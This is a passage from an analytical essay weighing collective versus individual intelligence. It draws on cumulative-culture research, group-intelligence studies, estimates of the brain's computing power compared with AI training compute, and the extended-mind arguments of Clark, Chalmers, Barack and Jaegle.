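Henrich replies in his original paper that failing to develop such useful tools is just as puzzling as losing them. Some archaeologists had suggested that the tools were not worth having in Tasmania's cold maritime climate. Henrich compares Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, which is even colder. People there hunted seals and birds as the Tasmanians did, but they also had bows, nets, barbed spears, sewn clothing and many bone tools. Their population was at least twice as large, and they were in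 contact with bigger groups to the north. The comparison is a good answer to the climate argument but much weaker evidence for the model, because two places on different continents differ in many other ways.

Comparisons across many societies should be more informative, but their results are mixed. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation. Only two linked larger populations to more complex culture, both in societies that produced their own food. Four found a link only with environmental risk. A further study, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013), compared 40 farming and herding groups and also found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits. Mark Collard also co-wrote the later critique, so the critics do not deny that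 the correlation sometimes appears. They think specialisation could explain it, since a large society can support full-time blacksmiths and carpenters, who have more time to practise.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that most of the negative studies counted the wrong thing. The model's N is the number of people who share information, and a small band of hunter-gatherers may learn from many neighbouring bands, in which case a census of the band would greatly understate N. The objection is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test. Until someone measures how much contact groups had, a defender of the theory can explain away almost any small population with complex tools.

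The other part of the dispute is about how people learn. Vaesen and colleagues point out that children in small societies learn many skills from their parents, whereas the model has everyone copying the best person in the population. Henrich had already considered this. If learners copy the best person a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, his equation becomes

Δz = p[−α + β(ln N + 0.577)]

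A small p slows the change but does not turn growth into decline, so the critical population stays the same. Population size stops mattering only when p is exactly zero. The reply cites evidence that people usually learn from their parents first and then from others who are more successful, which would make p greater than zero.

That answers the claim that learning from parents removes the effect altogether, but the equation rests on the generous assumption that children who copy their parents lose no skill on average, so it gives no change when p = 0. If they also copied their parents imperfectly, the losses would occur whatever the value of p, while the gains from finding the best teacher would shrink as p fell. A population that relied heavily on parents would then need many more learners to maintain the same skill.

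Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depends on it, which seems right. The model shows how people could lose a technique without becoming less intelligent, but the surviving evidence from Tasmania is too thin to show that this happened there.

### Group size in the laboratory

Experiments can vary the size of a group while keeping everything else the same. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had people play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Players could make simple virtual arrowheads or a more complex fishing net. They could see other players' scores and choose one player's work to study.

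Larger groups were more likely to have someone still making nets at the end. But *Group size and cultural complexity* (Andersson and Read, 2014) reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse for their size. *Derex et al. reply* (Derex, 2014) estimated that a person playing alone would have an 80 per cent chance of making only arrowheads. If players did not affect one another, the chance that nobody in a group of n made nets would be 0.8 to the power n. The table compares this with what happened.

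| Group size | Groups with no net-maker at the end | Observed share | Expected share if players were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 of 15 | 53% | 64% |
| 4 | 5 of 12 | 42% | 41% |
| 8 | 2 of 12 | 17% | 17% |
| 16 | 1 of 12 | 8% | 3% |

The observed shares are close to the expected ones, and Derex found no significant difference at any group size. Individual players in larger groups were somewhat more likely to make nets, but this could easily have been chance (P = 0.11). So the experiment gives no good evidence that larger groups made their members better or worse at making nets. A group of sixteen usually kept the net because at least one member did.

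This is a modest kind of group ability, since we could say the group "knows how to make nets" when only one person in it does. It still matters a great deal for cumulative culture, because one good net-maker can teach the next generation, and a group of two is much more likely than a group of sixteen to have none.

Other experiments, using different tasks, found benefits from larger groups. Kempe and Mesoudi's *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation* reported a benefit among 80 people solving jigsaw puzzles. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes an experiment on tying complex knots, in which people who could learn from five members of the previous generation did markedly better than people who could learn from only one.

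But more teachers do not always help. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, asked 543 students to make paper planes that would fly as far as possible. Some students saw one plane from the previous generation, while others saw two or four. Over eight generations, flights became 1.21 metres longer when each student saw one plane. Flights became 0.22 metres longer with two planes and 0.23 metres shorter with four, but neither change could be distinguished from chance.

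The larger groups had produced better planes at first, so their members had better examples to copy. However, they had to look at all the planes, including the bad ones, and they copied less accurately. Fay and colleagues suggest that the extra planes overloaded their memory. In Derex's game, players could ignore everyone except a high scorer. Henrich's model also assumes that learners can find the best person and copy them. A large population seems to help only if its members can tell who is worth copying, for example by reputation.

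Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, found that groups did best at producing complex innovations when they were large and only partly connected. *Divide and conquer* reports a similar result from a computer model. When everyone can copy everyone else, they may all settle on the same technique, which leaves fewer ideas to combine.

Derex and Boyd's experiment also comes closest to showing the kind of collective ability that defenders of the network view have in mind. Groups produced virtual artefacts more complex than any isolated person could produce in the same time. But the participants' own reasoning also played an important part in the innovations, since they had to work out how to build on what others had found.

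### Children, apes and the collective brain

If people depend so much on learning from one another, we might expect young children to be unusually good at it before they are good at much else. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* by giving the same tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans.

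On tasks about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or choosing the right tool, the children and the chimpanzees both averaged about 68 per cent, and the orangutans 59 per cent. On social tasks, such as following someone's gaze or learning a solution by watching a demonstration, the children averaged about 74 per cent and the apes 33 to 36 per cent.

These results suggest that an ability to learn from and communicate with others first sets children apart, and later gives them access to their culture's knowledge. But we cannot tell from this comparison how much of that ability is inborn. The children had already spent more than two years among people who talked to them and taught them. They also had the advantage of demonstrators from their own species.

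The study fits the idea that human intelligence develops through other people. But if children are better prepared to learn from others, part of the explanation for human intelligence lies in the learner's brain. The chimpanzees lived in sanctuaries and were used to humans, but company alone had not given them the children's social skills.

Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, go further and argue that a society and its social networks act as a "collective brain". They identify three main sources of innovation: lucky accidents, new combinations of existing ideas and small improvements. The rate of innovation depends on how many people are in contact, how accurately they learn and how much their ideas and practices vary. They also think that a larger collective brain makes its members more capable, and they use this to help explain the rise in IQ scores.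 This explanation resembles Dickens and Flynn's social multiplier.

The phrase compares people in a society to neurons in a brain. The comparison works fairly well for invention. Henrich describes how hunters in Tierra del Fuego made a bone-tipped arrow in 14 steps, using seven tools, four kinds of wood and six other materials. Small mistakes in straightening the wood or attaching the feathers greatly affected how the arrow flew. One person is very unlikely to have invented all of this. A population probably worked it out over many generations, which is close to Turing's view that the human community searches for new techniques.

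The comparison with neurons works less well for using the invention, because one Fuegian could make the whole arrow, while a single neuron cannot do anything like what the whole brain does. He needed other people to teach him the 14 steps, and perhaps to keep his skill from decaying over his lifetime, but once he had learned them he could carry them out himself. Cumulative culture is therefore strong evidence for the learning claim and for an ownership claim about invention, but much weaker evidence that the arrow-maker's intelligence belongs to his society.

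Modern technology makes this less clear-cut, because no one person can make an airliner. Each engineer has mastered only a part, and the organisation has to put the parts together. The engineers still need to be skilled, since the organisation could not build anything if untrained people replaced them. But no member has the ability to build the whole aircraft, so it is natural to attribute that ability to the group. It remains open whether groups also differ in some more general ability, as people do in their scores on IQ tests.

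### Testing a group as if it were a person

Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for a group equivalent of *g*. They put 699 people into groups of two to five. In the first of their two studies, 40 groups of three solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgments together and negotiated over limited resources. The groups also played draughts against a computer, to test whether their scores on the other tasks predicted how well they did on a separate one.

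Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single factor, which the researchers called *c*, accounted for 43 per cent of the variation among groups in the first study and 44 per cent in the second, which had 152 groups. Both figures are within the usual range for *g* in individuals. In the first study, *c* was also a much better predictor of how well a group played draughts than the members' average IQ was.

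More surprisingly, *c* had little to do with the members' own intelligence. Its correlation was only 0.15 with their average IQ and 0.19 with the highest IQ in the group, which correspond to about 2 and 4 per cent of the variation in *c*. Groups did better if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes, and worse if a few people did most of the talking. Groups with more women also did better, largely because the women scored higher on the eyes test.

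If this is right, it is better evidence for the ownership claim than anything in the history of IQ scores, because the group does the task and its success depends on how its members work together during it. Two papers published in 2017 questioned different parts of this.

Credé and Howardson, in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed data from Woolley and colleagues and from later studies. They concluded that the evidence for a general factor, *c*, was weak because it explained little of the variation in many of the tasks. They also pointed out that a few groups who made little effort could make scores on different tasks correlate. Such groups would do badly at puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation alike, so the tasks would look related even if they drew on quite different abilities.

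Bates and Gupta, in *Smart groups of smart people*, accepted that groups differ on a general factor of intelligence but attributed the difference to their members. In three studies totalling 312 people, individual IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences in group IQ. When they combined two of the studies in a statistical model, individual IQ accounted for all of the general factor. They found no evidence that groups did better with more women or more equal turns at talking.

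The figures of 80 per cent and 2 per cent are hard to reconcile, but part of the gap may be statistical. Errors in measuring IQ or group performance weaken the correlation between them, so the estimated link will be stronger in a model that separates a general factor from such errors. The correlation also depends on how much the groups vary in ability. If researchers form groups of three at random from a population with a standard deviation of 15 IQ points, the groups' average IQs will have a standard deviation of only 15/√3, or about 8.7. Because the groups differ less in ability than individuals do, manners and motivation can explain a larger share of the differences in their performance. A low correlation among such groups does not mean that a group of people with an IQ of 80 would do as well as a group with an IQ of 120.

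In *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021) pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, *c*, which predicted performance on tasks outside the original set. How well a group worked together predicted *c* better than its members' skill did. The share of women also predicted *c*, through the members' average ability to read other people.

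The pooled analysis is far larger than Bates and Gupta's three studies, so it is strong evidence that some general factor exists. But Woolley and her colleague Thomas Malone, who first proposed *c*, co-wrote it, and an equally large analysis by people with no stake in the idea would be useful. Its conclusion about collaboration is also hard to interpret, because able people may find it easier to divide up the work and notice who is best at each part. If so, some of what looks like good teamwork is an effect of the members' intelligence.

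If Bates and Gupta are entirely right, a group has no source of intelligence beyond what its members bring. Its score would still belong to the group, just as a relay time belongs to the team even though you can predict it quite accurately from the four runners' times. If Riedl and colleagues are right, groups of equally able people can differ in how much they achieve because of how they work together. That supports attributing performance on group tasks to the group, but it does not show that the members lack intelligence of their own.

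The *c* factor measures groups against other groups, so a high *c* does not mean, as is often assumed, that a group did better than its best member would have done alone. Every group in a study could do worse than its best member would have done alone, and the researchers could still find a strong *c*. Showing that groups have abilities that individuals lack requires comparing groups with individuals directly, as Derex and Boyd did.

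### Why machines may need less of this

If no single person could invent the bone-tipped arrow, a machine that matched only an untaught brain would have a great deal to learn, but it might not need a society like ours to learn it. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that people rely on cumulative culture because they have short lives, one brain each and no way to copy one brain's contents into another. On this view, teaching and language are partly ways of getting around these limits. Machines need not have the same limits, since what one system has learned can be copied directly into another.

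In Henrich's equation, perfect copying makes α and β both zero, so skill never declines, however small the population. But it never improves either, because all progress in the model comes from copies that turn out better than the original. Machines that shared everything perfectly would keep what they had, but they would need another way to discover things. They might run experiments or try many different approaches, which could again make it useful to have more than one machine. The Tasmanian case and the group tests don't suggest that machines couldn't do this, and they don't bear on Searle's thesis about understanding.

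## Measuring machines against the computing power of one brain

Some forecasters of human-level AI estimate how much computing a human brain does, then predict when computers will do as much. Defenders of the network view object that this measures the wrong thing, because no brain achieves much by itself. The strength of this objection depends on what a forecaster uses the estimate for.

### From the retina to the whole brain

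In the early 1970s the roboticist Hans Moravec was trying to make a computer judge depth from pairs of images. His machine did about a million operations a second, which was much too slow even for that. His adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI, thought that existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence and that only some theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls disagreeing and trying to work out how much computing power human-level intelligence needed. His first figure was a trillion (10¹²) operations a second, which people in the field thought was horribly pessimistic.

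That argument was about what a machine would need to match a brain. A computer a million times slower probably can't do it, but one of equal speed might not either.

Moravec's better-known estimate, in *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998), starts with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Robot vision programs already did part of the retina's job, so he could compare the two:

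1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each signals edges or motion in one patch of the image about ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion (10⁹) instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

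The last step is the weakest. In the 1980s Moravec scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by volume, and got 10¹³. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, but it isn't obvious that a larger neuron does more computing.

Joseph Carlsmith, who reviewed estimates of this kind for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that different ways of scaling up from the retina to the whole brain give factors from a thousand to a million. He also points out in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020) that the retina does more than detect edges and motion; for instance, it can anticipate movement and signal that something expected has not appeared. Neural networks that predict the retina's output need perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations a second for the retina alone, which would put the whole brain between 10¹⁶ and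 10²⁰. He is very unsure of these figures.

Moravec turned his estimate into a date by following the price of computing, and expected a $1,000 machine to reach 10¹⁴ by about 2030. His date for intelligence also relied on the premise, stated in *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), that growth in computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive. He supported this in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) by observing that AI programs tend to improve as fast as the hardware available to researchers. He still allowed for a delay in *Rise of the Robots*, where he expected machines of this speed to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

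### One brain for $1,000, then all of them

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the computing power of one brain more directly. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations a second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023. He then multiplied by 10 billion people to get 2 × 10²⁶ for the human race, which he expected $1,000 to buy around 2049.

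Kurzweil believed that computing per dollar was doubling every year, so a brain estimate ten times too low would make these dates only about three years too early (a tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings). His own dates varied by about that much. *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (Scientific American, 2008) gives 2020 for one brain and 2055 for all human brains.

The price trend was the bigger problem. Computer scientists now usually measure computing speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), where a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. In 2020 a chip that did 10¹⁴ FLOP/s cost about $10,000, according to Carlsmith, so $1,000 bought roughly 10¹³ FLOP/s. Reaching Kurzweil's figure by 2023 would have taken a 2,000-fold improvement in three years, but doubling every year gives only an eightfold improvement. Moravec's target needed only a tenfold improvement by 2030.

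Kurzweil accepted that a computer as powerful as a brain would not automatically be as capable as a person. He expected the necessary software to come from studying the brain, because scans and models of it were also improving exponentially. AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, replies that he never compared the speed of that progress with that of hardware, so he did not show that the software would be ready in time.

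Kurzweil's figure for the human race has another flaw, which matters more to the network view. He added up the computing power of 10 billion brains and left out everything that passes between them, so his total would be the same if those people had never met, spoken or written anything down. Henrich's model of how Tasmanians could have lost their tools assumes, by contrast, that a population's skills depend on how many people can learn from one another. A computer that matched Kurzweil's total would, by his estimate, have as much raw computing power as humanity, but it would not necessarily know anything that humanity has found out.

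### Counting signals between neurons

Carlsmith's full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), relies most on a more careful version of Kurzweil's method. When a neuron fires, it sends an electrical pulse, or spike, to its synapses, the junctions where it connects with other neurons. Each spike can make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. This method estimates the brain's computing power by multiplying the number of synapses by the average number of spikes each receives per second, then by the FLOP needed to reproduce the effect of one spike.

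| Factor | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ | about 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 | recordings from neurons, and the energy that spikes use |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 100 | one addition at the simplest, with an allowance for complications |
| FLOP/s for the brain | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ | the product of the three |

The synapse count comes from a neuroscience textbook by Eric Kandel and colleagues. For the firing rate, Carlsmith relies mainly on a 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie, who worked out how much energy a spike uses and how many spikes the brain's energy supply can support. Lennie estimated 0.16 spikes a second per neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. The third factor is the hardest to estimate. If a spike simply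 raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, one addition will reproduce it. Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer, also included the rise and fade of a spike's effect over some 20 milliseconds, and allowed 40 FLOP for that. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOP allows for somewhat more computation.

Multiplying 10¹⁵ synapses by one spike a second and one FLOP per spike gives 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If the true average is ten spikes a second, the answer becomes 10¹⁶. Because the factors multiply, tenfold errors in all three could change the answer a thousandfold. Kurzweil's figure is high almost entirely because he assumes 200 calculations a second at each connection. With one spike a second and one calculation per spike, his total would fall to 10¹⁴, the same as Moravec's.

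Carlsmith warns that most published estimates use the same basic method, so they could agree and still all be wrong. A simulation that updated every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike had arrived, would need at least 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Extrapolating from a detailed neural-network model of a single neuron gives about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain. But many neurons may duplicate one another's work, in which case simulating each of them would be wasteful.

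Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what a brain does, "given the right software, which may be very hard to create". He sees a less than 10 per cent chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. He consulted more than 30 experts, but stresses that neuroscientists have reached no consensus and that he is not a neuroscientist.

He also stresses that he is estimating how much computing power would be enough, which may be more than the minimum. Counting the bricks in an old bridge shows how many are enough to build one, but a better design might use far fewer. He considers only whether a machine gives the right outputs for given inputs, not whether it is conscious, so his estimate has no bearing on Searle's thesis.

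Even a complete wiring diagram of a nervous system may reveal little about the software it runs. Biologists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations. With so few neurons to simulate, computing power can hardly have been the main obstacle.

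### Thirty years in FLOP

Running an AI system usually takes a small fraction of the computing needed to train it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. In 1998 Moravec had already suggested training programs on factory supercomputers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own computer, then copying the results into the robots.

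People have no separate training phase, so the nearest equivalent is everything a brain does while its owner grows up and learns a trade. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, which gives

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing used to train AI models, lists the training run for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table compares the computing used to train Grok 4 and an earlier model, Claude 3 Opus, with a human lifetime of learning under different assumptions about the brain.

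| Assumed FLOP/s of a brain | FLOP in 30 years | Claude 3 Opus (1.6 × 10²⁵), in 30-year lifetimes | Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶), in 30-year lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 1,600 | 50,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 16 | 500 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 0.16 | 5 |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | less than 0.001 | less than 0.001 |

The figures for the models are uncertain too. Epoch AI inferred its figure for Claude 3 Opus from the model's test scores, and labels its estimate for Claude Opus 4 "speculative". Epoch finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so models newer than Grok 4 have probably used more than it did.

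On the middle estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, training an AI model first used more computing than a human brain does in a lifetime no later than GPT-4. On the higher estimate of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, this happened around February 2025, when xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Training runs of this size were still far short only if a brain performs something like 10²¹ FLOP/s.

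GPT-4 nevertheless could not do most of the work of an adult with thirty years of learning. Computers powerful enough to run a brain-like system existed even before GPT-4. In 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku did 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, four times the top of Carlsmith's main range, but nobody had a program that could make it as capable as a person. Matching the brain's computing power was therefore not enough by itself to determine when machines would match people. Moravec's original point still holds, though, because nobody has got anything like a person's range of abilities out of a million operations a second.

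This delay could be evidence that machines lacked a culture or a society, as defenders of the network view might argue, or equally that they learned inefficiently from whatever they had. The FLOP totals can't distinguish between these explanations.

The thirty-year total also leaves out a great deal of work done by evolution and by other people. Griffiths suggests thinking of evolution as something like a first round of training, which gives a newborn a head start in learning from few examples. People then spent centuries discovering what the child learns at school. A machine that started without that head start or those discoveries would probably need far more than 10²⁴ FLOP, although one that learns from human writing gets many of the discoveries ready-made.

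### A brain, an educated person or a civilisation?

In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the idea that intelligence is all in the brain as a fallacy. She draws on research into embodied cognition, which treats thinking as dependent on having a body and using it to act in the world, so her criticism is partly about the body and not only about other people. Learning from other people also matters, since a surveyor with a body could still be unable to measure a hill if nobody had taught her trigonometry.

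Magnus Vinding, a philosopher, puts more weight on tools and culture. *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"* (2017) addresses the claim that intelligence is the only advantage people have over lions. Vinding replies that an intelligent person without arms or legs would lack the tools to do anything about a lion. He argues that people came to dominate other animals through the combination of an upright walk, vocal cords, skilful hands and a brain that could acquire culture, which they used over time to make better tools. The brain is therefore necessary for almost everything we achieve, but not sufficient.

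Vinding even says that the size of the world economy is a better guide than IQ to how well a randomly chosen person can achieve a wide variety of goals. That is plausible if we compare people from different centuries. A person of average ability today can cross an ocean in a day, which no genius could do in 1700. But everyone alive today lives in the same world economy, so its size cannot explain why one person can solve an equation and her neighbour cannot, and IQ is more useful for that.

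The best comparison for a machine therefore depends on the claim being tested. Her brain is the right comparison for the claim that a computer has enough hardware to do what a surveyor's brain does while she works, and FLOP/s is a reasonable but rough unit. If the claim is that a machine has reached human-level AI, it has to be compared with the surveyor herself, including what she learned. The machine would need a way to acquire the same knowledge, and a fair test would give it a theodolite, or at least the readings from one. An estimate of her brain's FLOP/s accounts for neither requirement.

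FLOP/s is also a poor measure of how much each part of a larger system contributes. A surveyor whose office computer contains the $10,000 chip has 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on her desk, ten times the low estimate for her own brain. Yet we would not say that the chip does most of the surveying, because it may be used to draw maps on a screen while she decides where to measure and notices that a reading must be wrong.

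The problem is worse for a whole civilisation. If we allow 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for each of Kurzweil's 10 billion brains, humanity does as much computing in 50 seconds as Grok 4's training run took. Nearly all of that computing goes into seeing, walking and other things that leave no lasting knowledge, and much of the rest repeats what somebody else has already worked out. What a civilisation can do depends on what its members discover, keep and pass on, and we can't measure that by multiplying one brain's computing power by the number of people. Anyone who claims that a machine will outperform all of humanity, as some people mean by superintelligence, has to compare results, such as how many new proofs or medicines each produces.

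Carlsmith can accept almost all of this. His report notes that many tasks need a body or information-processing outside the brain, and says that he is estimating only the brain's share in those cases. His later paper, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), says that people exercise their abilities within an inherited culture. Mitchell's and Vinding's objections count more against forecasters who treat the arrival of hardware with the brain's computing power as the arrival of human-level AI. Kurzweil and Moravec came closer to doing that, though both also gave arguments about where the software would come from.

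Individual brains still deserve attention. Chimpanzees raised among people do not become surveyors, however many tools and teachers they have, and the earlier comparison of children with apes suggests that part of the explanation lies in the learner. Vinding was responding to an exchange between Tobias Baumann and Lukas Gloor, one of whom suggested that a species above a certain threshold of intelligence can reap all the benefits of culture. Vinding doubts that there is a single threshold, because people differ in many separate abilities and benefit from culture to different degrees. But he lists a brain that can acquire culture among human advantages. Hands and vocal cords matter too, but a person born without the use of either can still learn physics.

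The same reasoning applies to machines. If every AI developer can draw on the same books, instruments and networks, the difference between a machine that can use them and one that can't is mostly in the machine itself. A defender of the network view can agree that the capable machine, like a student, would achieve nothing without the books.

However, this makes the brain important, but not its FLOP/s. A chimpanzee's brain has roughly a third of the volume of a human brain, so Moravec's method puts it at about 3 × 10¹³ instructions per second, compared with 10¹⁴ for ours. That difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in any of the estimates. A computer in 2020 could have exceeded both figures, but its owner would still have had to work out how to make it learn like a child rather than a chimpanzee.

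## Otto's notebook: does the intelligence belong to the person or to the larger system?

The claim that intelligence belongs to the larger system fits inventions that people built up over generations fairly well, but most of the people discussed so far could do their tasks alone once they had learned how. Philosophers have looked for a clearer case in people who can't, such as a man who keeps his memories in a notebook. If some of his thinking happens on paper, his intelligence isn't a property of his brain alone, and there may be no good reason to extend it to the notebook but no further.

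### A memory on paper

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) compare two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum, reads that it is on 53rd Street, and walks there too. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because the information was in her memory, ready for use. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, since the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

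This argument rests on the principle that if something outside the head does a job we would call thinking if it happened inside the head, we should call it thinking too. "The Extended Mind" illustrates this with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that turning a shape through 90 degrees in your head takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while turning it on the screen with a button takes about 300, including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, as well as to position it. If a brain implant did the turning, we would count that as part of the player's thinking. When the computer does it, the only obvious difference is the location, and the dispute is over whether location matters.

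Someone could steal Otto's notebook, but a surgeon could also damage Inga's memory, and she can't use it when she is asleep. Clark and Chalmers think that what matters is whether the information is there when its owner needs it. They list four features of Otto's case that make it convincing:

1. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
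3. He trusts it automatically.
4. He consciously accepted it at some point in the past, which is why he wrote it down.

They are unsure whether the fourth is necessary.

Even if Clark and Chalmers are right, their case is about belief, not intelligence. The notebook makes Otto better informed, but nobody would call Inga more intelligent for learning one more address. The larger system is also still Otto. They conclude that he consists of his living body together with the notebook, so the beliefs still belong to him. They allow that someone's beliefs could lie partly in other people, such as a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favourite meals, but those beliefs would still be the customer's.

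### Finding a ship's position

A ship's navigation team is a better case for the network view, because the work is spread over several people. To fix a ship's position near land, sailors on deck sight landmarks and call out the compass direction, or bearing, of each one. Another sailor writes the bearings down, and another draws each one as a line on the chart. The ship is where the lines cross. Each sailor may know a bearing, but nobody knows the ship's position until someone draws the lines.

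The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins made such a team his main example in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). As Rupert (2004) explains in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, Hutchins attributes mental states to the team as a single unit that remembers, perceives, has expertise and can be biased when weighing a hypothesis. Hutchins also claims a team can be in a mental state that none of its members is in. Rupert accepts that groups may perform a sort of computation, but he thinks we become confused when we ask whether they have minds.

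We can say that the team found the position without settling that question, just as we can say that a firm mapped a county. There is a good case that the task, in this sense, belongs to the team. But a single navigator could take the bearings and draw the lines herself, although she might be too slow near rocks. The team's success therefore doesn't show that her ability to navigate belongs to the team. Showing that would take an argument that also applies to individuals.

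### Battery, wire and socket

In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) offer such an argument, defining intelligence as the disposition to perform tasks successfully. A disposition is what something would do in the right circumstances, whether or not those circumstances ever arise. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, and a student who is good at mathematics could solve problems she has never seen. Dispositions can also be weak. Someone who makes bad pancakes still has some disposition to make pancakes, while a rock has no disposition to play tennis. Because the definition concerns performance and not understanding, the argument does not bear on Searle's thesis.

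They next ask which system has a given disposition. Suppose a wire connects a battery to a socket, so that any bulb you screw in lights up. The battery alone can't light a bulb because its current has no path to one, and the wire and socket can't because neither supplies a current. No two of the parts can light one either. So the disposition to light bulbs belongs only to the three parts together.

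To turn this into a general test, they use an idea from the philosopher C. B. Martin. A fink is something that stops a disposition from showing itself just when it otherwise would. Martin's example is a wire that can conduct electricity but goes dead whenever someone connects it to a battery, perhaps because a second wire short-circuits it. Barack and Jaegle argue that a fink must always be an addition or change to the system that has the disposition, and never that system as it stands. Their reasoning is as follows:

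1. If a system has a disposition, then it would respond in the right circumstances, given how it actually is.
2. A system that prevented its own response would not respond in those circumstances.
3. So a system that prevents its own response doesn't have the disposition.

They use the term "autofink" for a system that supposedly has a disposition and also prevents it, and they conclude that no such system is possible. If a system looks like an autofink, either it lacks the disposition or we have drawn its boundary in the wrong place. By this test, the whole circuit qualifies as the system disposed to light bulbs, and the battery alone does not.

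They then apply the test to three people with Alzheimer's disease. This time Otto has no notebook. He tries to walk from his hotel to the Metropolitan Museum of Art in Manhattan and takes wrong turns, but he eventually gets there because the street grid limits how lost he can get. Notto has a notebook and succeeds more often, but without it he does no better than Otto. Wotto has lost his phone on a hike in the woods, and he wanders at random, unable to find his car.

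They conclude that the notebook and the street grid are parts of the systems that navigate. They then generalise that agents can't perform tasks without suitable surroundings, so every agent on its own is an autofink, and only an agent-in-context can be intelligent.

Their circuit suggests where this goes wrong. It can't light a bulb unless there is a bulb, yet they don't count the bulb as part of the system. We add the bulb to see whether the system works, and Manhattan could play the same role for Otto. They first treat it that way, saying that Otto passes the test because he would navigate if he were in Manhattan. Later they say that Otto without Manhattan fails the test, so Manhattan must be part of the system. Whether the test counts Manhattan as part of the system depends on whether we have already decided that it is like the bulb or like the wire.

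It also seems odd to say that Wotto prevents himself from navigating, when he merely lacks a phone or a path. Barack and Jaegle reply that a fink doesn't have to do anything. In their example, a person disposed to stay awake after coffee won't stay awake without enough oxygen, and a lack of oxygen can't act. That is true, but the disposition still belongs to the coffee drinker, and the lack of oxygen only keeps it from showing. We could likewise say that Wotto has a limited ability to find his way, which doesn't show in the woods.

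### What a plant needs and what is part of it

Barack and Jaegle raise a related objection themselves. A plant is disposed to produce oxygen and needs carbon dioxide to do so, but the carbon dioxide in the air is not part of the plant. Otto's notebook might likewise be something he needs but not part of what is intelligent. They call this the problem of external grounds, describe it as profound, and accept that their test can't solve it, because the test picks out everything a performance needs, including things that are not parts of the performer.

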